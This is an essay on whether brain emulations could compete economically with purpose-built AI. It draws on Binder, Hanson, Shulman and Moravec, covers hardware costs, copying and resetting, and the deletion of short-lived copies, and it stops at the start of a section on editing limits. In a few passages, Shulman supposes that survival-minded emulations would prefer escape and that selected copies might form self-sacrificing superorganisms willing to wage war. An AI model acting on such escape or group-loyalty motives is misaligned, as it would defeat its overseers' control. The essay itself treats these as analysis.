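# Human cognitive limits as an economic handicap for brain emulations

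## What a brain emulation is and which human limits it would keep

A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but economists and AI researchers have been asking since at least the 1990s what work such a model could do, because it would be a worker that its owner could copy, store, and run on faster or slower machines. It would also have the weaknesses of the person it came from. It would read at a human pace, hold only a few items in mind at a time, get tired and bored, and have to put its thoughts into words before anyone else could use them. Engineers design and train purpose-built AI systems, such as large language models, for their tasks, and these systems either lack these weaknesses or have them in a different form. People who have thought about emulations disagree widely over how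 much this difference would matter in a market.

### From a brain to a program

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, divide brain emulation into three steps. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain to learn how the cells behave. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice. This produces a wiring diagram, or connectome. Finally, they write a program that represents neurons as equations and connection strengths as numbers, tune the numbers until the program's activity matches the recordings, and connect the program to a simulated or robotic body so that it can sense and move. The wiring diagram alone is not enough. According to the neuroscientist Patrick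 Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, it leaves out how much current a connection passes, how long the signal takes, and the electrical properties of the cells at either end.

Zanichelli and colleagues also separate emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the right outputs for given inputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes as the original, down to a chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It would write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares simulation to a weather model, which drifts away from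 the real weather after some days because its approximations are coarser than the atmosphere. It compares emulation to a laptop program that reproduces the logic of an old games console and can therefore run the console's games correctly indefinitely.

That essay responded to a March 2026 announcement by the chief executive of the start-up Eon Systems that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company had released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The team's technical write-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), more modestly described the fly as a work in progress. Critics pointed out that the brain model only chose among a few ready-made commands, while a separate controller with the walking gait already built in moved the legs. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same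 video. Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, then made the point by experiment. They connected the wiring diagram of a roundworm to the body of a virtual fly and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The virtual fly walked highly realistically, even though roundworms have no legs. Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied a brain.

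As of late 2026, models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce simple behaviour. The largest complete wiring diagram, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone*, is of a male fruit fly with some 166,000 neurons. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain; the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the same resolution is also a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole.

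Human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Better software could shorten that wait. Automated tracing has helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, according to figures from Zanichelli and colleagues. But a human brain has 86 billion neurons, and at $100 each the wiring diagram alone would cost $8.6 trillion.

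### Why the limits come with the copy

Builders who work this way do not need to understand how a brain remembers or plans. If they copy the parts and connections accurately enough, the model should do whatever the brain did. This is the main appeal of the approach, but it also means the model should keep the brain's limits. On the usual view, a person can hold only a few items in working memory because of how the brain's circuits are arranged, and the builders copy that arrangement. A model that could hold thirty items would differ from the original somewhere, and to that extent would fail as an emulation. The diary-trained language model writes like its author without sharing the author's memory span, because it produces sentences by a different process.

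Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, argues that people building an AI have more design freedom than people building an upload, his word for an emulation. They can use any algorithm that works, whereas an upload has to reproduce all of human brain function in its relevant details. Evolution fitted that function to the constraints of living tissue, which may have little to do with what runs well on a computer. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of a society of emulations, or "ems". Hanson likewise assumes that an em has the mental habits and style of the person it came from, and that nobody can usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks because brains remain poorly understood.

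Nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Current models largely omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how whole networks of neurons respond. Tiredness and motivation depend heavily on these chemicals, so a cruder model might never tire, but it might also lack the motivation to do anything. It is hard to see how anyone could know this in advance.

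Many of the handicaps of human workers come from the body, and nobody would need to copy them. An emulation does not catch influenza. Hanson's ems need not suffer hunger, physical exhaustion, pain or grime, even though their wages are near subsistence, and most of them work in virtual offices, so they have no commute. The model would still include the brain regions that produce hunger, but it would also need stand-ins for hormones and the other signals that a body sends to its brain. Its operators could prevent hunger by setting those signals to indicate a full stomach at all times. They could not remove the limits of working memory this way, because it has no such input to adjust.

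### Four kinds of limit

It helps to sort the limits an emulation would keep by what would relieve them. This classification does not come from any of the works cited.

Reading and speaking are limited to a certain number of words per minute of experience, and faster hardware relieves these limits by fitting more experience into each clock minute. An emulation with a speed-up of N experiences N hours, called subjective hours, in one clock hour. If it reads 250 words per subjective minute, it reads 250N words per clock minute. At N = 10, it can read eight hours' worth of documents in 48 clock minutes.

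Running an emulation faster would not enlarge its working memory. At a thousand times human speed, it would still hold the same few items in mind at once. If a problem required more, it would only get stuck sooner, unless it wrote things down or broke the problem up as people do. Extra processors would not obviously help either, because a faithful emulation has a fixed set of neurons and would leave the added processors idle until somebody redesigned it. Sotala suggests that more parallel computing power might give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, with several trains of thought running together. That may be true of a mind designed to use the extra power.

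Fatigue and boredom are temporary states, so an emulation's operators can remove them by restarting it from a snapshot, a copy saved while it was fresh. The emulation then loses whatever it learned after the snapshot was made. Hanson also expects emulations to grow less flexible with experience until, within a few subjective centuries, they can no longer compete with younger ones. Restarting from a younger snapshot would restore their flexibility but erase the experience they had gained since.

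The remaining limits are delays in the outside world. A cell culture may take a week to grow, a customer may not answer until tomorrow, and a court may not sit until March. Neither faster hardware nor a fresh snapshot shortens these waits. An emulation left running at N = 1,000 would experience the week as nineteen years, so its operators would presumably pause it to save hardware time. Purpose-built AI faces the same delays, so they matter less than the other limits when an employer is choosing between the two.

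Real jobs involve all of these limits. A lawyer reviewing a long contract meets a rate limit in reading each page, a capacity limit when a clause on page 90 changes the meaning of page 4, and a state limit when fatigue sets in late in the afternoon. Learning is harder to classify. It looks like a rate limit, since a trainee running at ten times the speed would finish in a tenth of the calendar time. But that holds only if the emulation includes the rules by which experience changes the connections between neurons, and much about those rules is still unknown.

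### What an employer would compare

Working memory matters to an employer only because it affects how much useful work a given amount of hardware yields and how soon, in calendar time, the work is ready.

These two measures can come apart. Suppose an emulation needs h units of hardware to run at human speed and produces q units of useful work per subjective hour, averaged over all the hours it runs, rest included. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, probably within at least a factor of a million above and below the human rate. Speed-up N then takes hN units of hardware and gives qN units of work per clock hour, and the work per unit of hardware per hour is

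qN / hN = q / h.

N cancels out of the cost per page because an emulation that reads the day's documents in 48 minutes uses ten times the hardware for a tenth of the time. Running it faster delivers the work sooner but doesn't reduce the expense of slow reading. If hardware cost rises faster than speed, as it may well do near the machines' limits, the faster emulation costs more per page. For h, Sotala repeats Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate that running an upload at human speed would take between 10^18 and 10^25 arithmetic operations per second. This ten-million-fold range is far too wide to support a price estimate.

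Whether these limits are a handicap also depends on whom else the employer could hire. Most of them don't put an emulation at a disadvantage to a biological worker, who has them too. The emulation is the less expensive choice whenever running it costs less than the wage for the same work, and that wage will soon fall once an owner can train one worker and copy it a million times. Sotala, drawing on Hanson's earlier papers, reasons that owners might keep making copies until the pay a copy could earn fell to the cost of its hardware. Hanson puts almost all wages in such an economy within about a factor of four of that cost.

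An emulation's slow reading and small working memory put it at a disadvantage against purpose-built AI, which does not share these limits. Like the emulation, the AI is software that its owner can copy, run all night and restart at will, so the features that made the emulation cheaper than a person give it no advantage over the AI.

Much of the argument about emulations shows only how they would compare with human workers. Hanson openly assumes that when emulations arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities, which leaves a substantial era of high demand for emulations' labour. But companies already sell AI that writes software and does skilled office work, while nobody has mapped the brain of a mouse. Hanson may still be right about what cheap emulations would do to human wages, but his reasoning leaves open whether anyone would hire an emulation when they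 could buy such AI instead.

For AI safety, the important comparison is between emulations and AI. Some people hope to emulate a few individuals whose judgement they trust, copy them many times, and give them research or supervision that they would hesitate to leave to an AI whose goals nobody can verify. Zanichelli and colleagues report a related hope, that AI with an architecture like our own might be easier to align with human values. Both hopes depend on somebody choosing to use the emulations. If an emulated expert costs a thousand times as much per finished page as an AI, its employer has to think the trust is worth that price and has to survive against competitors who disagree.

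## The view that inherited limits make emulations uncompetitive

The most pessimistic view of emulations as workers is that they would lose to purpose-built AI at nearly every task, because copying a brain also copies a design that evolved for other purposes. People who hold this view mostly accept that emulations are possible, but they expect that by the time anyone can run one, employers will be able to buy something better for ordinary mental work.

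### An early version

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for this view in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He imagined a vast computer network where uploaded people, and programs at least as clever as them, all sell work to pay for memory and processing time. Human minds do badly without senses, and he wrote that a person begins to hallucinate after twelve hours in a dark tank of body-temperature salt water. An uploaded mind would therefore need a simulated body and surroundings. He guessed that these might take a thousand times as much storage as the mind itself. The mind would also need everything on the network translated into objects it could see and handle, with data as books and accounting entries as coins. A chess program needs neither the simulation nor the translation, because it works directly on a compact mathematical description of the board.

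Moravec compared a human among AIs to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. He thought a few people might make a living from "human-flavored art", but that the rest would be tempted to replace parts of their minds with programs bought from the AIs, until what remained was no longer human.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same worry to individual skills, in a passage quoted in *Technology will destroy human nature*. He asked why anyone would need to know arithmetic if a firm called Arithmetic-Modules Inc. sold it by the hour. If outside suppliers offer every skill at a lower price, a whole human mind has little left to sell. A LessWrong thread, *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, later opened with the hypothesis that emulations would probably be obsolete before they were possible.

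### The argument in 2026

The fullest recent statement of this view is Damon Binder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), posted on LessWrong. Binder is a biosecurity researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He used the language model Claude extensively, and Claude wrote most of the appendices. He mainly asks whether emulations could make the arrival of human-level AI safer. He concludes that they probably could not, and much of his reasoning is economic.

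On this view, a faithful emulation has all the features of a brain that evolved under severe physical constraints. The brain can learn only in ways that the chemistry of its cells and the insulation of its nerve fibres permit. Much of its activity serves functions irrelevant to abstract thought, and it has more adjustable connections than a lifetime's experience seems to require.

Engineers might try to shrink the emulation by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate a larger system. Binder guesses that this could reproduce a person's responses over the next few seconds with moderate resources. He is much less confident about months or years, over which memories and beliefs change, because producing the training examples might require running the full emulation for that long. He also thinks a small network that faithfully reproduced a person's ways of thinking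 would still have the brain's inefficiencies.

Designers of purpose-built AI can drop anything that does not help with the task. Binder sees no reason to think that the human brain does mental work at close to the lowest possible cost, or that AI progress would stall just when it made emulation possible. For almost any mental task, he expects that somebody could train a specialised AI to do it better and more cheaply than any human, emulated or not.

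Binder also expects emulations to arrive after human-level AI, which he thinks will probably arrive within five to ten years. Even if that AI came tomorrow and took over all the analysis, people would still have to grow neurons in culture for months, test the method on mice, then slice, stain and image a human brain. Binder estimates that this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons guesses that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and appear by the late 2040s, though he allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median date as 2064.

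There used to be more disagreement, at least among enthusiasts, about whether brain emulations or AI would arrive first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. At conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% of respondents included whole brain emulation in their choices, compared with none in the group drawn from the hundred most-cited AI authors.

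Binder therefore concludes that the case for emulations must depend on something that requires a human, such as a particular person's identity or values, rather than on general mental work.

The machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin reaches much the same conclusion by looking at what AI already does. *Lena, or the road not taken* (2026) starts from a 2021 short story by Sam Hughes about Miguel Acevedo, the first person whose scanned brain others can run as a program. In the story, digitised brains, though not necessarily his, drive vehicles, write reports and translate. Belkin points out that AI systems now match or exceed these fictional workers at many of their jobs, while the largest brain scientists have mapped is a fly's. He thinks there will probably never be economic demand for the abilities of simulated brains, which carry the "legacy code" of evolution. In his view, using one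 to write software would make as little sense as using a person to do long division.

Novelists chose those jobs, so the match is weak evidence about work in general, and Belkin's "never" is an extrapolation. His better argument is that nobody needs to simulate a human to distil what humans do. This removes much of emulation's appeal, because language models acquired a great deal of human ability from human writing, and their makers did not have to understand the brain either.

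### Separating the limits from cost and timing

Most of Binder's argument would still stand even if engineers could give an emulation unlimited working memory and perfect concentration, and remove its need for sleep. He estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 chips comparable to the H100, an Nvidia processor for AI data centres. Renting them would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

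The memory needed to store the state of some 170 trillion connections between neurons determines the number of chips, so a brilliant emulation would need as many as a dull one. For the same reason, those chips could run the emulation at up to about five times human speed for no extra money. In that range, Hanson's assumption that cost rises with speed would not hold, and a subjective hour might cost as little as $8,000, which is still forty times the professional's rate.

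These figures are rough because they depend on programming shortcuts that nobody has tried on a network of this size, and Binder's estimates range from 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with living people, but would do little to help them compete with purpose-built AI, which runs on the same chips.

Timing does not depend on cognitive limits either. A brain with twice the memory span would take just as long to slice and image.

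Only one of the inefficiencies Binder lists, the restricted ways of learning, is a cognitive limit in the ordinary sense. The surplus connections and the activity irrelevant to thought raise hardware costs without making the person slower or more forgetful. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a person's behaviour, need not reproduce the surplus connections or the cells that regulate breathing. It would keep what shows in the behaviour, including lapses of attention and a tendency to lose track of long arguments. Binder is probably right that a compressed copy would inherit those habits, but it might avoid much of the hardware cost.

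Moravec's version relies more directly on the mind's inherited needs, since his uploads spend computation on a simulated world that other programs do without. But his thousandfold overhead now looks far too high, because one graphics chip can draw a passable virtual office, while running the emulated worker inside it would take thousands of chips on Binder's figures.

### If emulations were cheap and early

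Assuming that hardware is nearly free isolates the effect of the cognitive limits. Binder cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that 10^15 arithmetic operations per second might be enough to replicate the brain's mental work. An H100 running an ordinary neural network performs about that many. If distillation reached this level and an emulation ran on one chip for $2 an hour, which is a very generous assumption, it would cost a hundredth of what the living professional charges, and a great many professionals would lose their jobs to it.

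If the emulation needs three hours to write a 2,000-word memo, the memo costs $6. A language model would produce about 3,000 tokens for the same memo. Tokens are the units of text by which AI companies charge, each about three quarters of a word. At the prices Binder uses, $10 to $30 per million tokens, the model's memo costs between three and nine cents. Even if the model uses ten times as many tokens because it reasons at length before writing, the memo costs less than a dollar.

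At $40,000 an hour, the emulation's memo would cost $120,000, in line with Binder's remark that the ratio is about a million to one. Cutting the hardware to a single chip would reduce that by a factor of 20,000, to $6. The emulation would still cost seven to two hundred times as much as the model, largely because a person takes hours to write two thousand words. Inherited limits could therefore make emulations uncompetitive by themselves, but only once the much larger hardware problem was solved. The comparison also assumes that the two memos are equally good. If the emulated expert's memo were enough better, a buyer might be willing to pay the extra $5.

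Comparative advantage, the principle that people who are worse at everything can still find work, protects emulations less than it protects living people. A slow lawyer still finds clients because the fast one cannot take every case, and nobody can convert the slow lawyer's hours into anything else. But the owner of the chips that run an emulation can always use them for something else. By Binder's count, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could serve 1,250 to 2,500 simultaneous copies of a leading language model. The owner would do better with the emulation only if its work were worth more than all of theirs together. That is a demanding condition, though it could hold if the market had so much AI labour that another thousand copies were worth almost nothing.

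Arriving early would do more to make emulations competitive than low cost would. If emulations came before capable AI, they would compete mainly with living people, who share their limits, and price would decide who was hired, as it does in Hanson's scenario. That might not last. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, described emulation as "not a stable resting point". One reason to agree is that AI companies would be among the first customers for emulated engineers.

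Few people now expect emulations to arrive before advanced AI. Even *Digital people could make AI safer*, which gives reasons to want them, says the chance is small. Trying harder may not help. According to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a partly successful project would probably speed up AI, since extracting some of the brain's capabilities is easier than copying the whole brain. Binder's appendix estimates that a $100 million investment would change AI timelines by about a day. The two disagree about how much AI developers can still learn from neuroscience, but neither gives any reason to expect emulations to come first.

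Governments could also hold AI back by law. Binder regards a worldwide moratorium on further AI development as the best case for emulations, because it would give emulation technology time to mature. He puts the chance that emulations would be useful in principle at 10%, and the chance that world politics would then allow a moratorium also at 10%, so the chance of both is 1%. These figures are guesses, and he says the exercise is deliberately stylised.

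### Work that needs a particular person

The main reply to Binder and Belkin is that some buyers may want a specific human mind that they know and can hold to account. Binder suggests that an emulation might be valuable because it is a particular person with that person's expertise, because it has human values by construction, because the public trusts it for social or political reasons, or because its cognitive abilities are known and bounded. In the last case, the inherited limits would be an advantage, since a supervisor that thinks at roughly human speed and in human ways might be easier to predict. Binder replies that engineers could build such bounds into an AI far more easily than they could get them from a copied brain.

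On trust, he replies that an institution that wants human judgement can hire living people and give them AI tools, at a tiny fraction of the cost of emulating anybody, and that adding emulations would bring little extra legitimacy. The scan also kills the person, at least temporarily, and small errors in the emulation's learning rules might make the copy "effectively drunk or insane". He also does not accept that a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI, because researchers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model and will have spent far more effort testing it. Researchers who want to study human values can interview living people or consult models trained on human writing.

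Emulations seem to have little advantage over AI in work that requires an accountable person. Regulators require an engineer or doctor to sign certain documents so that there is someone they can fine, strike off or prosecute. A copy that its operators can pause or delete is a poor substitute. The living person who was copied could sign for the copies' work, but would have to check it, and could use that time to check an AI's work instead.

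Binder's answer is weaker when the buyer wants a particular person who is dead or fully booked. A living surgeon with an AI assistant can replace an emulated surgeon for most patients, but no living person can replace a dead composer whose admirers want another symphony by the same mind, or a company's founder whom the board wants in forty meetings at once. Some customers would pay thousands of dollars an hour for such an emulation, much as they now pay for an evening of a celebrity's time. They would be buying roughly what Moravec describes as human-flavored art, and they might not mind that the composer took a year to write it.

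Researchers might want emulations for reasons unrelated to labour. Schons argues in Asimov Press that an emulated brain would combine the realism of a living brain with the convenience of a program that scientists can alter at will. A laboratory studying memory loss or depression would want the human weaknesses left in. It would compare the cost of an emulation with that of other experiments, so a language model's speed at writing memos would be irrelevant.

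## The view that copying and resetting minds makes the limits cheap

On this view, an emulation keeps all its human limits, but its owner can avoid paying for them by using it differently. An employer of living people pays for their bad hours as well as their good ones. Someone who owns a snapshot of a worker on a good morning can start every job from that morning. The owner also pays for the worker's education only once, however many copies use it.

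### Shulman's procedure

Carl Shulman gave the first detailed version in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), when he was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He starts from the fact that a person's output varies a lot. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored with repetition, and they do nothing while asleep, so their best hour may produce far more than their average one. An emulation's owner can save its state regularly and pick out the most productive saved state. For each short task, the owner can run a fresh copy from that state, then delete it to free the hardware for the next copy.

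Many jobs require knowledge that the snapshot lacks. For these, the emulation first learns what it needs, and the owner then takes a new snapshot and makes a copy for each piece of the work. Suppose the file in a tax dispute takes three days to read. One emulation reads it, sleeping at night, and the owner takes the new snapshot on the fourth morning. Twenty copies, all rested and familiar with the file, can then draft one section each of the reply. None of them knows what the others are writing, so a twenty-first copy will probably have to read all the drafts and reconcile them.

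Shulman thinks the procedure might multiply productivity "severalfold" on tasks that take less than about an hour. He supports this with research on rest breaks in computer work and on medical errors during long shifts, but he doesn't calculate the multiplier, so "severalfold" is a rough guess.

Shulman treats that gain as a one-time multiplier and expects larger gains from experiments in education. An owner could teach the same subject to thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, start the next round from the best performers, and delete the rest. Nobody can do this with living pupils, because they differ from one another at the start and cannot be reset after a lesson. Some methods would work only on the particular mind they were tested on. He expects this to favour large groups of copies of one person, because they could keep building on results that nobody else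 could use.

Frequent deletion might also help an employer that wants emulations because it trusts them. Shulman points out that the owner could test a snapshot's loyalties exhaustively, in staged situations if necessary, and then delete each copy before new experiences could change its values.

### Hanson's labour market

Hanson describes an economy built around the same practice. An em starts the workday by making a short-lived copy, which he calls a spur, and the spur ends or retires by the close of the day. Many of the tasks take about a subjective hour, roughly as long as people can work well without a break. In his scenario spurs do most of the work, because they cut costs by a factor of two or three. Whatever a spur learns is lost, so an employer would presumably use spurs for work that teaches the worker little and give the rest to ems that go on living and remember what they learn.

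In his review of the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who performs five operations a day and does not need to remember one patient to treat the next. The owner lets the surgeon sleep for one night and saves a copy of the rested mind. When a working copy begins to tire, it finishes its current operation, and the owner deletes it and starts another from the saved one, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep. Holidays can work the same way. One em takes a holiday, and a thousand copies of it then do the day's work, all remembering a life of almost constant leisure.

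Alexander also suggests running an em a thousand times faster during its holiday, so that it returns from a week away after ten minutes. If hardware cost rises in proportion to speed, as Hanson assumes, this saves the employer time but no money, because the week costs the same to run at either speed. Copying does save money, because a thousand workers share the cost of one holiday.

The ems that do continue from day to day work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, since their wages barely cover their hardware. An employer who can hire a million copies of the best accountant in the world has little reason to hire an ordinary one, so Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", his word for all the copies of one original person. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and thinks they would tend to be clever, conscientious,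 calm, religious, married and at their best in the morning.

Copying also makes training cheap per worker, because an employer can train one em and then copy it. Hanson notes that employers would want trainees to vary a lot and workers to vary very little, which makes sense if they can train a hundred ems and copy only the best. Most working ems would be near the peak age for their job, which he puts at 50 subjective years or more.

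Hanson expects ems to become less flexible as they age, so they would retire after a few subjective centuries. He infers this loss of flexibility from how other complex systems age, since nobody has lived that long. At a thousand times human speed, which he considers typical, a career of two centuries would last 73 days. Slower ems would also have to cope with their jobs changing before their careers ended.

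Employers would sometimes value the forgetting itself. A spur can audit a firm's private records or counsel a client, report only what it is allowed to, and then end. Hanson also imagines a sealed "safe" for settling arguments. Two ems who disagree each send a spur inside, one spur tells the other the secret that its original cannot reveal, and the only information that leaves the safe is a single bit indicating whether they agreed. Shulman has a similar idea for treaty inspectors. A country can let inspectors look at everything with less fear that they will carry its secrets home if their operators regularly return them to a saved state.

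### Workers who accept deletion

Copying and resetting minds in this way requires workers who will do a good hour's work knowing it is their last. Shulman expects an emulation that cares mainly about its own survival to prefer escape. He therefore asks which beliefs and values that people already hold might make someone accept deletion.

One answer comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity between a person's present mental life and a later one, rather than personal identity. In his best-known example, a machine destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

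Shulman admits that the survey asked about a copy that carries on from where the traveller left off. A deleted spur has no such successor, only siblings that started from the same snapshot and know nothing of its last hour. He thinks that people who care about psychological similarity might still see deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before.

Other people might accept deletion without holding any such theory. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies took up her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, might agree to be replaced by a copy that would do more good.

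Hanson thinks ems would regard the end of a short-lived copy, or "spur", as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. That seems right for the em that made the spur, since it goes on living without the memory of an afternoon. It is less obviously right for the spur, which lives through that afternoon and has no future after it.

Employers may find willing ems even if this question is never settled. Slate Star Codex argues that at least some ems will see deletion this way, and that they will volunteer and get the work. According to Shulman, once competition has driven wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one group of emulations outbid the others for the machines they all need. Emulations willing to be deleted would therefore multiply, and the unwilling could no longer afford to exist.

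The scheme could work even if few people were willing to be deleted. If one person in a hundred would accept deletion, and willingness were unrelated to skill, an employer searching among 100 million workers would still have a million to choose from and could copy the best of them. The employer could also test at little expense whether a volunteer meant it, by starting a few copies and watching what they did in the last ten minutes before deletion.

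Shulman expects selection to produce superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members readily sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Most of his paper is about the pressures that would favour such groups, including competition between countries. He imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but the attacker would lose 90% of its population. This would be a disaster for people who value their own lives, but a superorganism could replace its losses with new copies and might consider the war worth fighting.

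Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the same economic gains. Ems have the advantage that they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists, including its starting resources and that it will end when it can no longer pay for itself. He compares this to farmers through most of history, who starved if their land did not feed them. Such deals would select somewhat for people who accept them peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to breed devotion to a superorganism.

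He also objects that an economy staffed entirely by brief copies of one central mind would innovate less. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and what they learn may be hard to merge into one mind. An em that is best on average across many tasks may be much worse at each task than an em that specialises in it.

Hanson is persuasive on innovation, but contracts seem to work less well for the shortest-lived workers. An employer can normally dock a slacker's pay or refuse to hire them again, but neither threat means much to a spur with 20 minutes left. The employer could stop hiring the spur's clan, but that would deter only a spur that cared about its clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families, and the arrangement seems to depend on this. That moves him somewhat closer to Shulman, although caring about a clan's reputation is much weaker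 than being willing to go to war for the clan.

Employers could avoid most of the problem by retiring spurs to very slow hardware. Hanson describes slow retirement as very cheap, which is true for a single em, but a job that used ten spurs a day would produce a thousand retirees in 100 days. At a thousandth of human speed, they would together cost as much to run as one working em. At a millionth of human speed, the cost would be negligible for a long time, but each retiree would experience one hour every 114 years, and it is hard to say how much better than deletion that would be.

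### Rivals that also copy and restart

Hanson's factor of two or three compares a spur with a worker who has to rest. The $6 estimate for a memo from an emulation on a single cheap chip assumed that the emulation worked every hour it ran. If its owner must also pay for its sleep and leisure, the memo costs $12 to $18. Using spurs brings the cost back down to $6, but a language model can write the memo for less than a dollar.

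Training one emulation and copying it saves a great deal compared with educating people one at a time, but it doesn't reduce the larger expense of running the copies. At Binder's estimate of $40,000 an hour for hardware, ten subjective years of training would cost about $3.5 billion. Shared among a million copies, that is $3,500 each, less than the cost of running one copy for six minutes. Every copy has the same slow reading and small working memory, so its owner pays for those limits in every hour of work.

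Resetting can even increase how much emulations have to read. If a spur discovers something useful, it has to write the discovery down before it ends, and any later copy that needs it has to read the note at a human pace. A company founder who sent forty spurs to forty meetings would remember none of the meetings and would have forty sets of minutes to read.

AI companies already work much as Shulman proposed. A language model starts each new conversation from the same trained state, and its operator can run thousands of conversations at once. Its developers paid for the training once. They did not have to find a time when the model was most alert, because it does not get tired, or find a talented person whose emulations would accept being deleted.

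Hanson could set this comparison aside because he assumed that other AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived. He based that on the field's rate of progress up to then. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, another Overcoming Bias post, he went further, saying that emulations would come before human-level AI of the usual kind even if emulations took many centuries. His assumption about other AI is now out of date because AI already does skilled office work.

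Hanson has another argument that depends less on who comes first. He observed in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, an Overcoming Bias post written before language models were good at office work, that old technologies often survive alongside new ones. People still walk despite having cars, and still build in wood despite having steel. He argued that an old technology lasts when the new one's advantage varies widely between uses, relative to its average size. Mental work is extremely varied, and so is software. Living brains have a general disadvantage because their biological hardware hardly improves. Emulations would remove it by running on the same computers as other software, so he expected them to win back many jobs that people had lost to machines and to keep some of them for a long time.

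This made him much more confident. The book had given at least a 5% chance that its analysis would usefully inform the future, and he now put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80%. He added that the scenario would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income.

The argument has two weak points. First, an emulation could run on the same chips as a language model but need far more of them. On Binder's figures, a memo from an emulated expert would cost about a million times as much as one from a language model. Second, by Hanson's own test, emulations would survive only in jobs where their advantage outweighed that difference in cost, and there may not be many.

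Hanson was also comparing brains with conventional software, which programmers assemble from separate modules and which becomes harder to change as it ages. He thought brains were far better integrated, and that matching them at what they do best would take unrealistically large investments. Language models don't fit this contrast well, because training produces one large network that handles law, programming and translation, and nobody writes a separate module for each. Hanson also thought it close to crazy to expect one team to find an insight that suddenly produced general AI. He may have been right, but general systems could arrive through many smaller steps and harm emulations' prospects just as much.

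Hanson's more recent statements are less confident. While GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was still making news, he guessed in *When Will Computers Be Smarter Than Humans* that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. In early 2024 he compared ems with language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in a conversation that also covered the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. In 2026 he was still presenting the scenario of *The Age of Em*, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

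He gave his fullest recent account ten years after the book, in the Info-Tech Research Group interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He said that emulations still had "a substantial chance" of being the first human-level AI, but that the future he had described might be "put off for longer than I had hoped". He attributed the possible delay to slower innovation rather than to language models. He expects the population to shrink because of falling birth rates and a wider failure of cultures to adapt, and innovation to slow as it shrinks.

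He noted that excitement about AI has come in bursts about every 30 years, and bet that the current burst will not be the last. He expects this one to triple the size of the software industry and leave most other jobs in place. Another boom in 30 years might produce machines that can replace people entirely.

That timetable does not obviously favour emulations. Thirty years from 2026 is 2056, eight years before Anders Sandberg's median date for the first human emulation. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, today's commercial systems would keep the work they can do now, on chips that would probably be much cheaper by the time anyone had an emulation to run. Emulations would be left with the jobs those systems could not do, where their main competitors would be living people. If hardware had become cheap enough, emulations would have the advantage over those people that Hanson and Shulman describe,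 since they could be reset to a rested state instead of sleeping again.

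## The view that the limits can be edited out

Resetting a tired emulation to a rested snapshot doesn't improve its reading speed or working memory. Some writers think its owner could go further and alter the emulated brain itself, because it is software. They think the altered brain could hold more in mind, stay alert and perhaps think in ways that no person can.

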